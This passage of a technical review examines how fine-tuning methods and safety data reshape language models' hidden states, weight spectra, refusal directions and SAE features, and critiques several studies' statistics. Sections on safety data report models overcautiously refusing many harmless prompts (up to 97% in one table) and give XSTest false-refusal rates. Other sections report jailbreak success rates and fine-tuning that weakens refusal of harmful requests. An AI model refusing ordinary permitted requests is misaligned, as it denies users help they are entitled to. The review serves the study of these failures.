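
The 0.048 figure is for WildJailbreak alone, though the paper's abstract presents it as the figure for safety data in general. The three safety datasets average about 0.10, which is half the value for general data. Refusals may not explain all of the remaining gap. Several of the most common phrases in the general data are in Spanish, and mixing languages raises diversity. The ratio also depends on how long the answers are, because it tends to fall as the total amount of text grows.

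Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples from Tülu 3, varying the share of safety examples. Their tool, FlowLens, combines the last-token hidden states from all layers and prompts into one cloud and finds its principal axes. They estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension at 2.98, so they kept three axes. Their alignment score is the absolute value of the cosine between a model's third axis and that of the model trained without safety data.

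| Share of safety data | Alignment score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 shares of safety data they tested, the correlation between the score and the refusal rate is about −0.94. But both change with the share, so the correlation doesn't show that the change in geometry causes the refusals. Oddly, a model trained on no safety examples refuses 63% of harmless prompts.

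Liu and colleagues interpret the falling score as a collapse in which variance concentrates in a few components. The score can't show that, because it measures the direction of one axis, not how much variance lies along it. The third axis is also a fragile choice, because if it and the fourth axis carry similar amounts of variance, a small change in the cloud can swap them and move the score towards 0.

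Their remedy raises further doubts about the diagnosis. They add a term to the training loss, which they call Variance Concentration Loss:

$$\text{VCL} = -(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the hidden states' variance on principal axis $j$, and the sum covers the top $k$ axes. The researchers apply the term to a window of layers and get the best results between 30% and 50% of the model's depth. In the abstract, they say that the term penalises excessive concentration. But training minimises the loss, and the minus sign means that more concentration lowers it. In the main text, they describe the term as encouraging variance to concentrate, which matches the formula.

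In tests, the remedy raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the 1B model answered from 51% to 86%, and the share that an 8B model answered from 56% to 89%. Resistance to harmful prompts also improved, and scores on general tests barely changed. If the formula is correct, the remedy increases concentration but made false refusals less common, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that concentration causes them. If the sign is a misprint, the results fit that claim better.

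Even then, the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of repetition. Adding safety data makes the answers more repetitive, but it also adds refusals and harmful prompts. A model may become overcautious from seeing many refusals, even if their wording varies.

### What the HH-RLHF results can't be

Refusal templates also probably don't explain the long displacements that Malhotra and colleagues found with harmless data. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) estimates that explicit refusals make up roughly 0.1% of the answers in OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and describes the share in HH-RLHF as comparable. *SEAL* reports a much higher share, 4.8%, presumably because it uses a broader definition. By either count, the harmless data in HH-RLHF have little in common with WildJailbreak.

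In the annotation by Chehbouni and colleagues, 44.5% of the preferred answers in the harmless part were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly. Many of these may be short and alike, which could still make the harmless data repetitive. Malhotra and colleagues don't report the diversity or length of the answers in each condition, though both would be easy to measure.

The evidence that uniform data leave a strong trace is better when the data share a subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, and averaged the result. Adding this average difference back into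 the model during generation produced text that resembled the training data. An AI agent with access to the differences identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

The researchers think the models learn a constant shift because every training example shares the same theme. To test this, they added unrelated web text while keeping the same 40,000 themed training texts. Just 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain some of the weakening. Ordinary chat tuning left almost no readable trace.

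HH-RLHF covers a wide range of subjects, so training on it is closer to chat tuning than to training on texts about a single topic, such as cakes. The differences between training on its helpful and harmless parts should therefore be subtle, and mixing the parts should weaken any trace specific to one of them.

### Does the training method matter more?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared SFT on safe answers with DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers. They built both training sets from the same 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then used 400 benign and jailbreak prompts to measure how far the last token's hidden state had moved from its position in the original instruction-tuned model.

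DPO moved the hidden states less than SFT, but it was also usually less effective at stopping attacks. With LoRA, SFT lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Qwen2.5-7B from 40% to 8%, while DPO lowered it only to 29%. The smaller movement may therefore mean that DPO had changed the model's behaviour less, not that it achieved the same result with less movement. Comparing checkpoints with equal refusal rates would separate the two explanations. DPO's effects aren't always small, since full fine-tuning with DPO on safety data cut Mistral-7B's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 57% to nearly zero.

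The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also affected how much hidden states shifted for each type of prompt. In SFT on refusals, LoRA shifted them less than full fine-tuning did for benign prompts, but more for jailbreaks. Averaging over all prompts could hide this difference.

The mix of data strongly affected behaviour. Full SFT on refusals alone reduced Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 54% to 9%, and models trained this way often refused harmless requests. With 12,000 general examples added, the score was 63%. Mixed data also changed the weights more than safety data alone, but the mixed set was four times as large, so the amount of training could explain the difference.

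Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, set out to vary the training method while keeping the data fixed. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT; SFT on answers that begin by reasoning about whether the request is safe; and ORPO, which combines imitation of preferred answers with a penalty when the model gives rejected answers too much probability. In each model they computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts.

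In all three models, the directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for instance, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Resampling the prompts changed the directions little in most cases. The researchers conclude that the training method, as well as the data, shapes how a model represents refusal.

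However, their data also varied. Ordinary SFT and SFT with reasoning used the same 16,000 general and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts that appear to come only from the safety dataset. The two kinds of SFT also used the same loss, but the answers for SFT with reasoning contained reasoning written by GPT-4o. The clearest difference in the study therefore comes from the answers rather than the training method.

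Those answers might change the refusal direction because they delay the choice between refusing and helping. After ordinary SFT, the model has to make that choice at the first token of its answer. After SFT with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen start every answer with the same marker and make the choice later. If Nguyen and colleagues took the hidden state from the end of the prompt, as is usual, that state no longer has to contain the choice. ORPO also trains the model to imitate answers that refuse or help straight away, so its similarity to SFT is not surprising. Part of the gap between SFT and ORPO could again be chance, because Nguyen and colleagues don't report repeated training runs with different seeds.

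### Content, repetition or method

Cao and colleagues provide the best test of what the answers contribute. They kept the method and the number of examples fixed and repeated every run. None of their five datasets was about safety. They used LoRA to train seven of their models on 1,600 examples per run. Training on Alpaca, a collection of varied instructions with direct answers, clearly weakened refusal in all 21 runs, typically raising compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Dolly, another general instruction set, clearly weakened refusal in 18 runs, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but the maths problems weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B in every run.

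Solutions to word problems are more uniform than answers to general instructions, but training on them usually had less effect on refusal and on the hidden state where the answer begins. This is evidence against repetition as the main cause. More likely, general instruction data teach a model to answer whatever it is asked, and this behavior extends to harmful requests.

The content of the answers therefore explains the differences best, at least for changes related to refusal. A shared theme can make a trace stronger and easier to read, as in the narrowly trained models, but there is only weak evidence that repetitive wording alone does this. The training method probably affects how far the hidden states move, although no experiment here compares methods on the same answers at the same level of refusal.

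If content matters most, the weak separation between the HH-RLHF runs makes sense, because both parts of the dataset contain conversations with similar assistants and few of the preferred answers in the harmless part are proper refusals. Comparing training on one fixed refusal with training on many wordings of it, using the same prompts and several seeds, would show how much repeating the same wording adds.

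## Do the representations spread out or contract?

Some studies of fine-tuning report that a model's hidden states spread over more directions, and others report that they contract. Still others report that the weights producing those states barely change in strength. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. SFT can raise one measure of spread while lowering another, and in at least one model the same measure rose on some texts and fell on others.

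### Effective rank in Tülu 3.1

The best evidence that SFT spreads hidden states out comes from Tülu 3.1 8B, which Ai2 made from Llama-3.1-8B using SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the last token's hidden states in the final layer at checkpoints throughout training. It rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. The rise is the opposite of the variance concentration that some researchers attribute to safety data, though safety examples are only part of Tülu's training mixture.

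Li and colleagues suggest that SFT needs extra directions because the model learns many individual examples. They point out that DPO's loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Contrastive training also makes the representations of image models more complex.

As the hidden states contracted during RLVR, the model's answers became less varied. On AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR improved the model's results when it had 16 attempts at each problem but worsened them when it had 256. These results all come from one sequence of training stages, so they can't show whether RLVR contracts the hidden states of any model or only of one that SFT and DPO have already expanded.

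A higher effective rank is not inherently good or bad. During pretraining, effective rank first collapses, then grows two- to threefold, then shrinks again while the model gets better at factual questions. Across the pretraining checkpoints of six models, effective rank correlated negatively with accuracy on SciQ science questions, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89.

### What the Anthropic-HH experiment shows

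Li and colleagues suspected that the expansion helps a model memorise its fine-tuning examples but makes it less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on about 161,000 preferred answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and another on about 17,700 chat examples from AlpacaFarm. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

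After training on HH-RLHF, checkpoints with more pretraining had lower loss on unseen HH-RLHF dialogues, but their loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or rose slightly. The researchers then had both copies answer prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and a Cohere language model judged which answer was better. The HH-RLHF copy's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining increased.

More pretraining probably widened the AlpacaFarm copy's lead rather than making the HH-RLHF copy worse. Both copies came from the same checkpoint, so the AlpacaFarm copy had the same extra pretraining. In another comparison, HH-RLHF copies from late checkpoints won nearly 50% of the time against the HH-RLHF copy of the final checkpoint, so there is no sign that they deteriorated. The AlpacaFarm copy also had an advantage on AlpacaEval, since the researchers chose AlpacaFarm as a dataset that should prepare a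 model well for that test. They conclude that a base model with more pretraining responds more strongly to the choice of SFT data, which fits these results.

The experiment is weaker evidence about geometry, because the effective rank in this comparison is that of the base checkpoint before SFT. The falling win rate therefore can't show that the rise during SFT harms robustness. Much else changes as pretraining continues, including how much text the model has seen. It is also unclear how consistently effective rank rises during this model's pretraining. Effective rank correlates negatively with SciQ accuracy, which improves with training, and this suggests that it rises during only part of pretraining. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

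### Why persistence entropy is a different quantity

Tülu began as a base model, and its effective rank rose during SFT. In the three base models that Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned, H0 persistence entropy fell between the start and end of training, usually most with the harmless data. It rose in the instruction-tuned Phi-3. The researchers call the fall "compression" and the rise "enrichment", and conclude that the direction of change depends more on a model's starting state than on its size.

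The results for the base models need not contradict the Tülu result, because H0 entropy and effective rank measure different things. Effective rank is higher when the variance is spread more evenly over the principal axes, while H0 entropy is higher when the points join up at more similar distances, so one can rise while the other falls. Suppose 160 points lie evenly spaced along a straight line. All 159 finite H0 bars are equally long, so the entropy has its maximum value of 5.07, but the effective rank is only 1. If the points move into 80 tight pairs, each on its own perpendicular axis and all at the same distance from the centre, the effective rank rises to 79. Eighty of the bars shrink to almost nothing, so the entropy falls to about $\ln 79$, or 4.37.

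Falling entropy means only that the distances have become less even, so the word "compression" is also misleading about size. Similar prompts may have moved together, or unusual ones may have moved away. For example, if all the bars start equally long and one prompt moves away until its bar is 20 times as long as the others, the entropy falls from 5.07 to 4.85 even though the cloud has grown.

The evidence that a model's starting state determines whether its entropy rises or falls is weak, because Phi-3 was the only instruction-tuned model. If each model's entropy were equally likely to rise or fall regardless of earlier training, Phi-3's would still change in the opposite direction from all the others in one study in eight. The three kinds of data don't add independent evidence, since all three Phi-3 runs started from the same model.

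The direction might also depend partly on how close each model's entropy was to the maximum of 5.07 before training, because a model that starts very close to it can hardly go up. Training the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model with the same recipe would be a much better test, and Gemma 3 1B is available in both versions.

### Local dimension and performance

In several tasks, performance improves as local intrinsic dimension falls. *Less is More* also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a drop in the average local dimension over tokens tends to predict later performance gains.

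In one of its tests, a BERT model learned to recognise seven emotions in dialogues. The mean local dimension dropped from 9.94 to 7.25 after the first pass through the data, then climbed back to about 8 by the end of training. The loss on validation data, which the model had not trained on, also started to rise after the first pass, a common sign of overfitting. But the model kept getting better at rare emotions until about the third pass, while its score weighted towards common emotions declined after the second. Stopping training when the dimension was lowest would have produced a model worse at rare emotions.

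The rule worked better for TripPy-R, a system that tracks what a user wants during a conversation. Its validation loss reached a minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally suggest stopping there, but its accuracy kept improving and its local dimension kept falling until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. The local dimension was therefore a better guide to when to stop training than the loss. It behaved much the same way on the training data, so a developer could use it without labelled validation data.

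A third test used small transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the task from the grokking study discussed earlier. Their local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps, then dropped in the runs that went on to generalise. In runs trained on only 10% or 15% of the possible sums, the dimension stayed high and the model never learned to answer sums it hadn't seen.

"Predict" is a strong word for some of these results. In the addition task, the dimension began to drop at about the same time as accuracy on new sums began to rise, and in TripPy-R the dimension and accuracy levelled off together. None of the tasks concerns helpful or harmless answers, and BERT and RoBERTa (the model inside TripPy-R) are older models that read text in both directions.

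*Less is More* also fine-tuned GPT-2-medium, a decoder-only model like those in the alignment studies. Training it on Wikipedia lowered the local dimension of its representations on unseen Wikipedia text but raised it on Reddit comments and customer-service dialogues. Training on the dialogues instead lowered the dimension on unseen dialogues and hardly changed it on the other texts. Whether a model's representations seem to contract can therefore depend on whether the test prompts resemble the training data. Li and colleagues used general web text for their pretraining measurements. If they also used it for Tülu, the effective rank might have changed differently on prompts similar to Tülu's SFT examples.

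Even on the same text, local dimension can fall while effective rank rises. A flat disc has a local dimension of 2 and an effective rank of 2. Fifty straight threads that cross at one point, each perpendicular to all the others, have a local dimension of 1 nearly everywhere but an effective rank of 50. Fine-tuning could produce a similar change if it sorted tokens into many groups that each varied along few directions but differed from one another along many.

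### Do the weights stretch or rotate?

Fine-tuning changes hidden states by changing weights, and several studies have looked for a pattern in the weight matrices themselves. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and adds a multiple of one direction, $u_i$, to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of the response, and the list of singular values is the weight spectrum. Fine-tuning can change the strengths, rotate the directions, or do both.

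The spread of the hidden states can change even when the weight spectrum is stable. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, and its inputs have a variance of 1 along the first input direction and 9 along the second. The outputs then have a variance of 9 in both directions, so their effective rank is 2. If fine-tuning swaps the two input directions, the output variances become 81 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.07, although the singular values are still 3 and 1.

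Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, report that SFT distorts the weight spectrum while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) preserves it. They studied a Qwen3-8B model trained with SFT and then RLVR, and two Qwen3-14B models, one trained with each method, that were about equally good at maths. SFT shifted the singular values more and rotated the leading singular vectors further than RLVR did. In the 14B models, SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, compared with 68.3% for RLVR.

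By contrast, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) found that singular values stayed nearly constant in both SFT and RL fine-tuning. The researchers used full fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test variant. Accuracy on the variant peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the original rules kept improving. The decline correlated with rotations of the singular vectors.

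*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports the size of some of these changes. In the first attention layer of the Llama model, singular values changed by at most about 0.005. In a feed-forward matrix, the principal angles between the old and new singular vectors started at 25–30 degrees and rose towards 90. Llama's accuracy on the card-game variant fell from 17.5% to 9.0% during SFT, and reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4%. When the researchers gave the reinforcement-learning model the SFT model's singular vectors, accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6% in Llama, but only from 19.8% to 19.0% in Qwen.

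Large rotations with almost constant singular values are less surprising than they look. If training adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. The vectors can turn much further when neighbouring singular values are close together. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

and change both zeros to 0.01. The singular values move by only about 0.006, but the singular vectors turn by 32 degrees. Large weight matrices have many closely spaced singular values, so almost any small change will rotate some vectors a long way. The rotation alone is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism, and the experiments that replace the vectors are more informative.

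In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined the largest set of models, which came from 12 chains of SFT and reinforcement learning and had up to 14 billion parameters. They compared the list of singular values before and after each training stage, and the cosine between the two lists was always above 0.9999.

This is more compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result than it seems. They divided the length of the change in the list of singular values by the length of the original list. If every singular value grew by 5%, that ratio would be 0.05, but the cosine would be exactly 1. Even without uniform growth, a cosine of 0.9999 allows a relative change of about 1.4%. The change under SFT can therefore be small in absolute terms and still much larger than under RLVR. Much of that difference may come from the size of the updates. In the chains where reinforcement learning followed SFT, Qi and colleagues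 found that SFT accounted for nearly all of the total movement of the weights.

They also tested whether the changes in strength matter for performance. They wrote each update in terms of the original singular vectors:

$$P = U_0^\top \, \Delta W \, V_0$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ change the strengths of existing input–output pairs, and the other entries mix the pairs. For matrices that aren't square, part of the update can fall outside $P$. The researchers tested 25 training stages that had each raised a model's average score on five maths benchmarks by at least a point. In 24 of them, removing the diagonal part changed the score by no more than 4.3 points. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answers from the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and often got stuck in long loops of second-guessing itself.

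The 24 results are weaker evidence than they sound, because there was usually very little to remove. A square matrix 4,096 wide has only one diagonal entry for every 4,096 entries, so even a random update would lie almost entirely off the diagonal. In all but two chains, the diagonal part accounted for at most about 1% of the squared size of the update, and removing the same amount in a random direction also made little difference. Only the other two chains could really test whether singular values matter, and the values seem to matter in one chain but not the other. One was the DeepSeek-R1 case. In the other, removing the diagonal part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2.

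DPO illustrates how weights and hidden states can differ. Zhu and colleagues found that it left the weight spectrum of a Llama-3-8B model nearly unchanged, while Li and colleagues found that it raised the effective rank of Tülu's hidden states. These are different models, but the two results are compatible.

### The learning rate can reverse the direction

With LoRA, researchers can also measure the effective rank of the update, using its squared singular values as the shares. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for eight Llama and Qwen models trained on maths problems. The LoRA rank was 16, so the effective rank could be anywhere from 1 to 16.

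Under SFT, whether the effective rank of the update rose or fell depended on the learning rate. It fell during training at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-3}$, but began to rise after about step 25 at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The models that benefited from SFT performed best in this middle range. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the effective rank fell at every learning rate.

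To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned SFT into GRPO one step at a time. They first replaced the reference solutions with correct answers the model had generated, and the effective rank still rose at moderate learning rates. Then they weighted each answer by its reward minus the average reward of all answers to the same problem. If three of four answers are correct, for instance, each correct answer gets a weight of $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and the wrong one gets $-0.75$. With this change alone, the effective rank fell at every learning rate, as it did under GRPO.

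The weights now add up to zero, so whatever the answers have in common largely cancels out. In a simplified mathematical model, fitting the data concentrates the update in a few directions, while noise in the gradients spreads it out. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading relative to the concentration.

Malhotra and colleagues trained at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, within the range where the LoRA update spread out under SFT. Their hidden states need not have spread out too, because an update with many directions can still move all the prompts in much the same way. Their data and LoRA settings were also different. Still, the reversal is a reason to be careful with general claims about SFT based on a single learning rate.

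| Study | Object measured | Measure | Change during SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last-token hidden states, final layer of Tülu 3.1 8B | Effective rank | Rises (also rises in DPO, falls in RLVR) |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Last-token hidden states for harmful prompts, one late layer | H0 persistence entropy | Falls in three base models, rises in Phi-3 |
| *Less is More* | Hidden states of all tokens, final layer | Mean local intrinsic dimension | Falls on text like the training data; can rise with overfitting or on other text |
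| Zhu and colleagues | Weight matrices | Shift of singular values, rotation of leading vectors | Both larger than under RLVR |
| Jin and colleagues | Weight matrices | Singular values and vectors | Values nearly constant, vectors rotate |
| Qi and colleagues | Weight matrices | Cosine between lists of singular values | Almost none (above 0.9999) |
| Liu and colleagues | LoRA updates | Effective rank | Rises at moderate learning rates, falls at low and high ones |

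## Which layers and features change most?

During SFT, hidden states change most near the output in Gemma 3 1B, OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B. But in one set of experiments, models learned maths better when researchers trained only some of the earlier or middle layers, so the last layers don't necessarily learn the most. It is less certain which features change, because the tools for finding features can make a small change look large.

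### The last layers move furthest

Zhao and colleagues compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted models with no training after SFT, which ruled out most well-known families. OLMo 2 may not qualify either. Their survey lists OLMo-2-Instruct as a pure SFT model, but Ai2 also trained it with DPO and reinforcement learning. If Zhao and colleagues used that version instead of Ai2's separate SFT checkpoint, some of the change they measured comes from the later stages.

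In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The centroid moved by less than 1 unit in most layers, but its shift rose steeply over the last five, to more than 12. (The paper presents both results as the 32B model's, but it mentions 40 layers for the second, which fits the 13B model.)

The increase in $1 - \text{CKA}$ from 0.02 to 0.06 is modest. This measure grows with the square of a small change, so the arrangement of the texts changed only about 1.7 times as much. The jump in the centroid also partly reflects longer vectors, since hidden states grew much larger in the last fifth of the layers in both versions. But cosine similarity, which ignores length, also fell near the output.

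Measures that describe one model at a time, such as effective rank, had almost the same profile in both versions. Effective rank was high through the middle layers and collapsed in the last fifth, both before and after SFT. The last layers already turned hidden states into predictions before SFT. When Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from the 32B model's intermediate layers, accuracy on MMLU texts was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then climbed above 60% within the last 14. If SFT mostly changes which words a model prefers, we would expect the change to show up in those last layers.

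### Drift adds up

A large drift in a late layer may have started much earlier. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if the token vectors at the bottom stay the same,

$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta o_1 + \Delta o_2 + \dots + \Delta o_\ell$$

where $\Delta o_k$ is the change in what layer $k$ adds. If all 40 layers of a model change their output by 1 unit, the drift at the end is 40 units when the changes point the same way and about 6 when they are unrelated.

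A layer's output can also change because its input has changed. Suppose each layer enlarges an incoming difference by 10%. A change of 1 unit at layer 10 then grows to about 17 units by layer 40, even if the weights of layers 11 to 40 are unchanged. Finding where a change originates would require giving the old and new versions of each layer the same input and comparing their outputs.

Zhao and colleagues measured changes in the attention weights, apparently in separate training runs on another dataset. In the 13B model, the change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. They call such updates "aggressive", but the changes seem tiny. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the four attention matrices in one layer have a combined norm of about 205, so the last layer changed by only about one part in 2,000.

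Across layers, weight change correlated with cosine similarity at −0.79. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate strongly. The paper suggests that early layers change less because the gradient shrinks as it passes back from the output. If the researchers used Adam, whose updates hardly depend on gradient size, noisier gradients in the early layers would be a likelier cause.

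### Training only the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions to find out which layers matter for performance. In the 13B model, swapping the first or last fifth lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. They report a similar trend on other datasets, but differences this small can easily arise by chance. Even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effects of SFT.

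The training experiments give clearer results. The researchers divided each model into five equal blocks of layers and added LoRA parameters to only some blocks, keeping the total number of parameters nearly constant. They then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best choice of layers | Weak choice of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 19% | not given | 13.5% (last fifth) |
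| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% (second fifth) | not given |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% (middle three fifths) | 22% (first fifth) |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% (second and third fifths) | 25% (first fifth) |

The 7B model gains 9.5 percentage points, though the abstract gives the gain as 10.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a 9.5-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger models' 3-point gains could be, especially since the researchers picked the best of several combinations.

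Concentrating the parameters in fewer layers also gives each trained layer a larger adapter. This could explain part of the advantage over ordinary LoRA, but not the advantage over training only the first or last fifth of the layers, where the parameters were just as concentrated. The scores are odd because the 7B model outscored a model more than four times its size. They may depend as much on the details of training and testing as on mathematical ability.

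A finer test on the 13B model used ToxiGen, a dataset for recognising hateful statements about minority groups. Accuracy was 45.0% when the researchers trained only the first tenth of the layers, 47.7% for the fifth tenth, 42.2% for the eighth and 38.2% for the last. They recommend training layers between 20% and 80% of the depth, but the eighth tenth lies inside that range and did worse than the first. A range of 20–60% fits these results better. If ToxiGen was a yes-or-no task here, as it usually is, all four scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

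Zhao and colleagues think that training the last layers overwrites old features, while the middle layers can absorb new knowledge without losing what they had. To test this, they measured perplexity, a score that rises when a model predicts text less well, on two sets of instructions. Ordinary LoRA raised perplexity by at most about 1.3%, and middle-layer LoRA raised it by about 0.1%. This difference fits their theory, but even ordinary LoRA caused very little forgetting.

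There are simpler reasons why the layers that change most aren't necessarily the best to train. Every later layer can use a change made in the middle of the network, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. A change in the last layer can raise or lower the scores of words, but it can help the model work out an intermediate result and build on it only through the words the model writes.

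The last layers may also change a lot because the training answers differ in style from the model's own. Matching that style lowers the loss without improving the model's arithmetic. And because drift accumulates from layer to layer, training only the second fifth of a model might still move its hidden states most in the last layers. The researchers didn't report the drift of these partly trained models, which would have shown whether this happens.

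### Reading hidden states through an old dictionary

Chopra looked for the features that change by passing Gemma's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then adds up the features' directions to approximate the original state:

$$z = \text{JumpReLU}_\tau\big((h - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

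JumpReLU sets a feature to zero if its value is below a learned threshold $\tau$. People can often describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Chopra used SAEs that Google had trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. The largest SAE has 262,144 features. He kept the SAEs fixed while he fine-tuned four copies of the model on different tasks.

Each cell below gives two cosine similarities between the model before and after training, the first for the raw hidden states and the second for the SAE's feature lists. Each copy was trained on 2,000 examples, except the tool-calling copy, which was trained on 50.

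| Training data | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Layer 22 changed most on every task by both measures. Chopra concludes that the features changed substantially even though the hidden states appeared stable.

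Some of that contrast comes from the scale of cosine similarity, which barely changes when angles are small. On the safety data at layer 22, raw cosine fell from 0.984 to 0.980 between 400 and 2,000 training examples, while SAE similarity fell from 0.762 to 0.707. In degrees, the raw states had turned by about 10.3 and then 11.5, and the feature lists by about 40.4 and then 45.0, so both angles grew by about 12%. The SAE angles were about four times as large, but in this case they didn't show a late change that was missing from the raw states. On MultiNLI, the angle did grow faster for the feature lists, by 33% compared with 18% for the raw states.

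These angles are also consistent with the early burst in topological velocity. On the safety data, the raw states had reached about 90% of their final angle after a fifth of the examples, whereas a random walk would have covered about 45% of its final distance by then.

### Does the SAE exaggerate the change?

The threshold alone can turn a small movement into a large one. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 1, and their values for a hidden state are 1.01 and 0.99. The SAE's list is then (1.01, 0). If fine-tuning swaps the two values, the list becomes (0, 1.01). The cosine between the values before the threshold is 0.9998, but the cosine between the two lists is 0. Larger dictionaries often contain several features with similar meanings, so such a switch may reflect little change in what the model represents.

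The encoder also subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, which can remove much of the component that all hidden states share. The earlier example of a large shared entry showed that removing this component can greatly lower cosine similarity even without an SAE. Centred cosine would therefore be a fairer comparison than raw cosine.

An even better control would move every state its actual distance in a random direction, as in the baseline suggested earlier for topological velocity. If the SAE similarity also fell to about 0.7 in that control, the observed drop would show only that the states had moved, not that training had targeted particular features. Chopra reports neither comparison.

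The age of the dictionary is probably a smaller problem. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B could reconstruct the hidden states of the chat versions surprisingly well. Chopra cites this work as evidence that old SAEs are fragile, but its main result suggests the opposite.

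However, the SAEs didn't transfer in the first-generation Gemma 2B, and they did badly on the fewer than 1% of hidden states that had unusually large norms, such as those at the first token. Chopra used a different generation, Gemma 3, and started from the instruction-tuned model on which Google had trained the SAEs, so his models had less far to move than a base model becoming a chat model. A failure on 1% of tokens would lower the average similarity by only about 0.01. But he doesn't report how well the SAEs reconstruct the fine-tuned states, which would be the obvious check.

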